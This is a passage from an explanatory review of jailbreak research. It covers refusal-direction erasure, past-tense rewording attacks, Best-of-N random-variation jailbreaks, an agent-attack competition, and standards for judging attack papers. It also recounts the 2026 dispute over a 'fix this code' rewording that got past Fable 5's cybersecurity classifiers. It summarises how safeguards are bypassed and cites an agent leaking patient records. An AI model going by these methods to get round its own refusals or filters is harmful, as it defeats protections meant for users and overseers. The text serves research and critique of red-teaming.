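Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. They found several directions that worked independently, as well as cones of them. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights, and every direction in these cones can control refusal. Their method also had smaller side effects, reducing the drop in truthfulness test scores by 40% on average. The direction Arditi and colleagues found is therefore one of many that can control refusal.

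Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of requests too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of refusals in categories unrelated to safety intact. These results reconcile much of the disagreement, because a single control can move refusal up and down even if the model has several mechanisms for deciding when and how to refuse.

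Some of the findings still conflict. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied small Qwen models under attacks that supply the start of a reply, and found no single direction, layer or attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) that refusal depended on. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, disabling any one attention head left every refusal intact. The tests looked partly at the first tokens of the reply, whereas Arditi and colleagues worked with the end of the request, so the two papers may describe different stages of the same process.

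Different jailbreaks also act on different signals. *HARC* (2026) separates a signal for harmfulness from a signal for refusal. A role-play attack reduced only the refusal signal, an attack in which another model rewrites the request reduced only the harmfulness signal, and one that hides the request in computer code reduced both. In the first two attacks, both signals returned strongly during the reply, but too late to change its course. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of how much a reply's opening matters.

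Developers can make the refusal direction harder to exploit. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models on longer refusals with more explanation. Erasing the direction reduced ordinary models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points, but the retrained models still refused more than 90% of the time. The erasure also reduced the retrained models' general ability more than it did that of ordinary models, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with their other abilities.

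### Changes of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. It produced up to 20 versions of each, and an attack counted as successful if any version worked. These are the success rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
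|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The increase in success rate from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o combines the effects of rewording and repeated attempts. A single past-tense version succeeded 57% of the time, so rewording accounts for most of the increase. Under a different judge, the final rate was 65% rather than 88%. The future-tense control shows that tense matters a great deal for Claude and less for GPT-4o. But the past-tense and future-tense versions both turned commands into questions, which may explain some of the effect.

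Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack stopped working altogether, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals in the mix, the model refused 6% of the harmless requests, and the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. The model could evidently learn from examples to refuse harmful requests in the past tense, which supports the view that ordinary refusal training had not covered them.

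Refusal training in English carries over fairly well to other languages but less well to other tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that this is because a model represents the same request similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) supports the claim about languages. In all three models tested, erasing a refusal direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests removed nearly all refusals in the other languages that safety training covered. The claim about tense remains a hypothesis.

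The result for o1-preview shows that early reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, had the same weakness, though their answers were often less specific. The filters OpenAI had put in front of the o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

### Random variation and repeated sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, altered harmful requests in meaningless ways, such as random capital letters and scrambled spelling, until one version worked. With up to 10,000 tries for each of 159 requests, they succeeded on 89% with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time. People checked the replies that the automatic judge had flagged.

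The attack by Hughes and colleagues closely resembles the worst-of-k attack on rotated pictures, although they do not mention it. Both attacks rely on repeated tries to make at least one success more likely, and neither needs a gradient. Both also work better on some inputs than others. Some pictures withstood nearly every rotation, and some requests were hard to jailbreak on almost every model. The rank correlation of request difficulty between models was typically 0.6 to 0.8.

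An image classifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture, whereas a language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so some attempts would succeed even if the request never changed. Hughes and colleagues checked this by sending unaltered requests 500 times. For text, varying the requests worked on 3.5 to 22 times as many of them as resending them unaltered, so the variation mattered. When they sent the successful versions again, those versions worked only about 30% of the time for text, and the paper's introduction puts the overall figure at about 20%. They also found no connection between particular changes and particular requests. The attack seems to exploit randomness in the model's replies more than any fixed set of weaknesses.

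They reported that success followed an approximate power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate falls in proportion to a power of the number of tries, N:

−log(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ

Fitting a and b to the first 1,000 tries predicted text results at 10,000 tries to within 4.4 percentage points on average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the law is clean. Averaging over easy and hard requests can also produce a curve of roughly this shape. If half the requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.1% chance, the average success rate is 33% after 10 tries, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. The curve is useful for forecasting, but it does not explain why any single request succeeds.

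*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a figure for N tries is meaningful only if the prompt or the model's reply varies between tries, because repeating an identical exchange tests nothing new.

### Success rates and the models of 2025 and 2026

Repeating a harmful request can produce a high success rate without any jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent unchanged harmful requests to a model several times. The attack success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for typical refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal check by hand. A new jailbreak that reported 100% by the first method might therefore have contributed nothing. The result also shows that repeated sampling remained a weakness in 2026, since even at the lowest rate, a model that refuses once may comply later.

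The largest public test of the period was a competition to attack agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, held on an online platform called the Gray Swan Arena, where people competed for prize money by trying to make agents break their rules. They produced more than 60,000 successful attacks. In one example, an agent disclosed another patient's medical records after several messages. The count shows that determined people could still defeat the agents of 2025, but it doesn't show which weakness they used or how many tries each success took.

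Most of the work explaining why refusal fails uses open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers need access to the models' internals or training. This work is good evidence about common training methods but much weaker evidence about the leading closed models of late 2026, where a simple trick may have to get past filters as well as the model's refusal.

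## Standards for judging a simple jailbreak, tested on the vision record

By 2025, researchers were publishing so many jailbreaks that some had begun to ask which ones were worth publishing. That April, Javier Rando, who studies the security of language models, wrote in a post for ICLR Blogposts that jailbreaks had become a new ImageNet competition, in which people chase slightly higher success rates. A typical paper takes a method that already works on some model, alters it a little and reports a gain of 5%.

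### What a new jailbreak should show

Rando asks three things of a jailbreak paper. First, it should break a model or defence that someone claims is robust, using requests that the developer's own policies forbid. Second, it should not iterate on a known weakness. Researchers know that role play and encodings work, so another fictional scenario or encoding adds little. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch also adds little. Third, it should explore new threat models, meaning new assumptions about the attacker or the target. For example, the target could be an agent or a model that accepts pictures as well as text.

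Rando compares this with research on buffer overflows, a flaw in ordinary software. A program might reserve space for a name of 64 characters. If it copies in a longer name without checking its length, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which can include the address where the program should resume after its current step. An attacker can replace that address with one that points to instructions included in the name. After a classic guide, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", explained the method, finding the same flaw in another program helped that program's users but taught researchers little.

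Later work on overflows could still be a discovery. Chip and operating-system makers adopted a protection that lets a program write to a piece of memory or run it as code, but not both, so injected instructions no longer run. Roemer et al. describe an attack that injects no code. It links together short snippets already in the program, and can make the program do anything the attacker wants. Intel and AMD had changed their processors to support the protection, so this attack clearly broke something people thought was strong. But the attacker must still have taken control of the same part of memory, so a strict reviewer could call the attack an iteration on a known weakness. The rule makes more sense if "known" refers to why a system fails and not just where it fails.

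Rando also recorded some replies from colleagues. One was that people find it hard to judge the impact of their own work and tend to think their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help judge it. Another was that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems. Others said systems are getting harder to attack. Rando accepted this too, but credited most of the improvement to closed systems with many components, and noted that people had still broken all of them in some way.

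### Purpose and measurement

Rando and colleagues set a more flexible standard in their position paper. They see at least two good reasons to study attacks: to expose real security problems and to advance scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason and reviewers to judge it by that reason. A security paper can be valuable even if nobody can precisely define the potential harm, as long as it is clear and immediate. A scientific paper should choose a narrow, well-defined problem, as researchers did when they limited changes to pixels.

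They do not claim to know which inputs should count as new. A model that repeats a harmful sentence on request produces harmful output, but this reveals no weakness worth knowing about. They found no general standard for separating such cases from real findings.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put more weight on measurement. They blame the slow progress on image classifiers largely on a race for better benchmark numbers without careful testing. Most of the proposed defences later failed, often against attacks that already existed when the defences were published. Schwinn and colleagues define the quantity that a test of robustness should estimate as

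worst change = the maximum, over all permitted x̃, of d(f(x), f(x̃))

Here x is the original input, x̃ is an altered version, f is the model and d measures how different two outputs are. For an image classifier, d can be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, and the permitted versions can be all pictures within eight brightness steps of the original. An attack gives a lower bound on this maximum, and a mathematical proof of robustness gives an upper bound.

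For chatbots, researchers have not agreed on d or on the permitted changes. Schwinn and colleagues therefore suggest studying one kind of harm at a time, on open models that anyone can test again. Some benchmarks mix copyright with other harms. If a developer never trained a model to avoid copying text, the model will do badly on the copyright questions even without an attack, and a combined score does not separate those failures from the ones an attack caused.

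### The image attacks under each standard

The table applies these standards to the main paper on each image attack. The last three rows add criteria that the history of those attacks suggests.

| Standard | FGSM | One pixel | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks something claimed to be robust | No | No | Partly: training against small pixel changes did not help much |
| Avoids iterating on a known weakness | No: known since 2013 | Partly: the limit to one ordinary colour was new | No: observed in 2015 |
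| Explores a new threat model | No | Yes | Yes: no norm limits the change |
| Has a clear purpose | Yes: understanding | Mixed | Yes: what robustness should cover |
| Is simple to measure and repeat | Yes | Partly: results depended on the set of pictures | Yes |
| Makes a prediction that could fail | Yes, several | Hardly | Yes |
| Compares the attack with random changes | Partly: as a control in training | Yes | Yes |
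| Changed how people train or test models | Yes, both | Little, outside work on sparse attacks | Somewhat |

FGSM does worst on Rando's three demands, and a reviewer with a strict novelty rule would have rejected the paper. Rando suggests that researchers ask whether they are looking for a new vulnerability that explains how security fails or just a better attack on an old one. Goodfellow and colleagues had a worse attack on an old vulnerability and an explanation that other people could test.

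Rando's post is mainly about papers whose only result is a higher number, so it would be unfair to read it as a case against FGSM. But its advice could mislead if used as a checklist. PGD repeats the FGSM step, which sounds like the kind of iteration the post discourages, yet training models against PGD became the defence that lasted.

A reviewer applying the novelty rule would also prefer the less informative paper on rotations. Fawzi and Frossard made the observation first, but Engstrom and colleagues added search comparisons, controls and defences.

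The one-pixel attack, by contrast, introduced a striking new limit but had weaker evidence. A baseline can be worth including even when it makes the main result less impressive. The paper's random baseline was one of its most useful parts because it suggested that many of the pictures were easy targets.

For a jailbreak, the simplest baseline is to send the plain request as many times as the altered one. A stricter baseline changes the wording just as much but leaves out the supposed cause, as researchers did with neutral openings and the future tense. The main score of the v0.5 benchmark in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and under jailbreak attempts. This helps to show how much the attack contributes, but neither a large gap nor a high success rate explains why the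 model failed.

### The problem of hindsight

These judgements come years after the three image attacks were published, and all three became well known. It is easy to pick criteria that suit papers already known to be influential. There may be dozens of forgotten attack papers with good predictions and careful baselines. If so, those criteria are worse guides to importance than the table suggests.

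Part of the answer is to separate what a reviewer could see at the time from what became clear later. In 2014, a reviewer could see that the linear explanation made predictions about which models would share errors, but could not have known how much FGSM would change training, or that people would learn from its failure as a defence to test defences against stronger attacks. The last row of the table therefore can't be used as a rule for accepting papers. It is better treated as the outcome that the other rows should predict, though three cases are far too few to show whether they do.

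Correctness would also have been a poor test. The linear explanation of adversarial examples turned out to be incomplete, and there is still no full and correct account. A reviewer can more reasonably ask whether an explanation is clear enough for someone to find out if it is wrong.

In the table, the 2015 observation about rotations and the 2016 work on single pixels both came before the papers that drew wide attention. These two cases count against novelty as a predictor of influence, but they don't show that the papers that drew the attention deserved it.

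A fairer test would take every attack paper from one year's conferences, hide the authors and later citations, score the papers, and compare the scores with what later researchers used. Similarly, Schwinn and colleagues promised to revisit their own arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part. Until someone does this for attack papers, the reply that impact is hard to foresee remains a good reason not to enforce any of these standards too rigidly.

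### Where language models differ

The comparison with images also has limits. A norm bound on changes to a picture kept the correct label the same, since replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, and let researchers compare attacks of the same size. Rando and colleagues explain that jailbreaks don't need a bound for the first purpose, because there are some answers a model should not give, whatever the input. As a result, researchers mostly work without any bound, and attackers may use role play, very long prompts or random edits, or retrain the model.

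This makes "simple" harder to define. FGSM is simple in an exact sense, since it uses one gradient and one step of size ε. A one-sentence jailbreak may be short only because someone spent weeks finding it. Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could set similar artificial limits for text, such as a fixed-length prefix or a limited number of changes to a sentence. The field has mostly studied realistic attackers instead, which is reasonable for security but leaves scientific papers without a common scale.

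Tests of language-model defences also lack one of the best checks available for image classifiers. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can always swap it for another, so if a defended network survives an unlimited attack, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this check fails for language models, because even unlimited attacks needed a lot of manual work, and automated ones usually fell well short of 100% success even on undefended models. A failed jailbreak was therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a failed FGSM attack. The gap may have narrowed since February 2026, when, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute introduced a much stronger method for attacking closed models.

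It is also harder to agree that a jailbreak has worked than that an image has been mislabelled. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 work by Souly and others for a basic scoring mistake, which is to count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. A model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. People without expert knowledge can't always tell whether an attack has worked, for example when they have to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. If the judge is a second language model, a defence that filters outputs in much the same way can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful replies.

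Finally, anyone can repeat the 2014 experiments on MNIST, but a jailbreak of a closed model may not be repeatable, because developers update these models without announcing it. A system may also include filters around the model, so an outsider often can't tell which part failed or whether it still fails. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, so researchers may have no agreed way to report a jailbreak and others may have no way to check it later.

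### The "fix this code" dispute

A three-word prompt raised all of these difficulties in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies) to block dangerous cybersecurity uses. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and on June 12 it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

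Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, through several manual steps. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to do exactly this. (She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*.)

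On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. In a later account, it added that Fable had also, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All the other models Anthropic tested on the same task, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris mentions, since a script that checks a security fix often has to try to exploit the flaw.

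The administration disagreed. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had jailbroken the barrier between the public model and the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. His account is second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside the government. Fortune (2026) reports that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One of them told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that other models did not pose the same kind of threat because they were not at Mythos's level.

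In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, gave an official account on the record in testimony to a House committee. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). In these reports, neither Kessler nor Sacks named anything the prompt had made Fable do that other models could not do.

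The two sides were partly answering different questions, one of which was whether the prompt got past a safeguard. The answer depends on whether "review" and "fix" are the same request. They have different purposes, but anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaws were, which is much of what Fable had refused to reveal. Anthropic later called the technique a way to bypass the safeguards. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defenders.

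Anthropic argues that the bypass is compatible with its claim of safety because the classifiers have what it calls a safety margin. They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a prompt can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic's July description of the safeguards lists fixing simple flaws as benign and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. But it lists developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable should refuse, and the single demonstration seems to belong in that category. Other models could produce it too, which is a good argument that it did little harm but doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

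The other question is whether the bypass mattered. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that there was no jailbreak, but also gives the case against that view, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worry is that it got out. The post proposes settling the question with an experiment on real, unpatched code in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. One group, not knowing where the flaw is, would try to exploit the code using Fable and the disputed prompt, while another group would try with the weaker models. If the first group did no better, the prompt gave them nothing extra.

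That experiment includes a baseline and a prediction that could fail. The tests Moussouris describes could not settle the question, because the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted. Anthropic's tests on weaker models show that what Fable did was ordinary, but not that the same prompt could never have produced more.

Rando's demands give a mixed verdict on the Amazon finding. Anthropic had advertised very strong safeguards, so the target was a good one. But it had claimed only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and had warned that narrow ones would exist. CNAS adds that the UK AI Security Institute had already developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours, according to Anthropic's own documentation. Rewording a refused request is also an old trick. As science, the finding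 added little. As security research it could still have been important, but under the standard of Rando and colleagues that depends on a clear and immediate harm, which was the very thing in dispute. (Two of the four, Rando and Nicholas Carlini, work at Anthropic, although they made the argument before the dispute.)

The episode also led to new ways of scoring jailbreaks by severity. Anthropic is drafting a scale from 0 to 4 with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. CNAS proposes similar criteria, but also considers whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task by an agent. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* has an older score that gives 40% of the weight to how many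 companies and models the jailbreak affects.

None of these scales gives credit for novelty. On Anthropic's scale, a simple and widely known trick scores higher than an obscure one, whereas a conference reviewer would rank the obscure one higher. But a trick that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

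"Fix this code" would probably score zero as well by Anthropic's own measurements. An official who thinks the prompt gave access to the full abilities of Mythos would score it much higher, and assessors can't use the scale to settle that disagreement without the missing experiment. The draft also allows assessors to raise a score if a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that developers can't patch quickly. Moussouris described this jailbreak in similar terms, but as a reason to leave the model alone.
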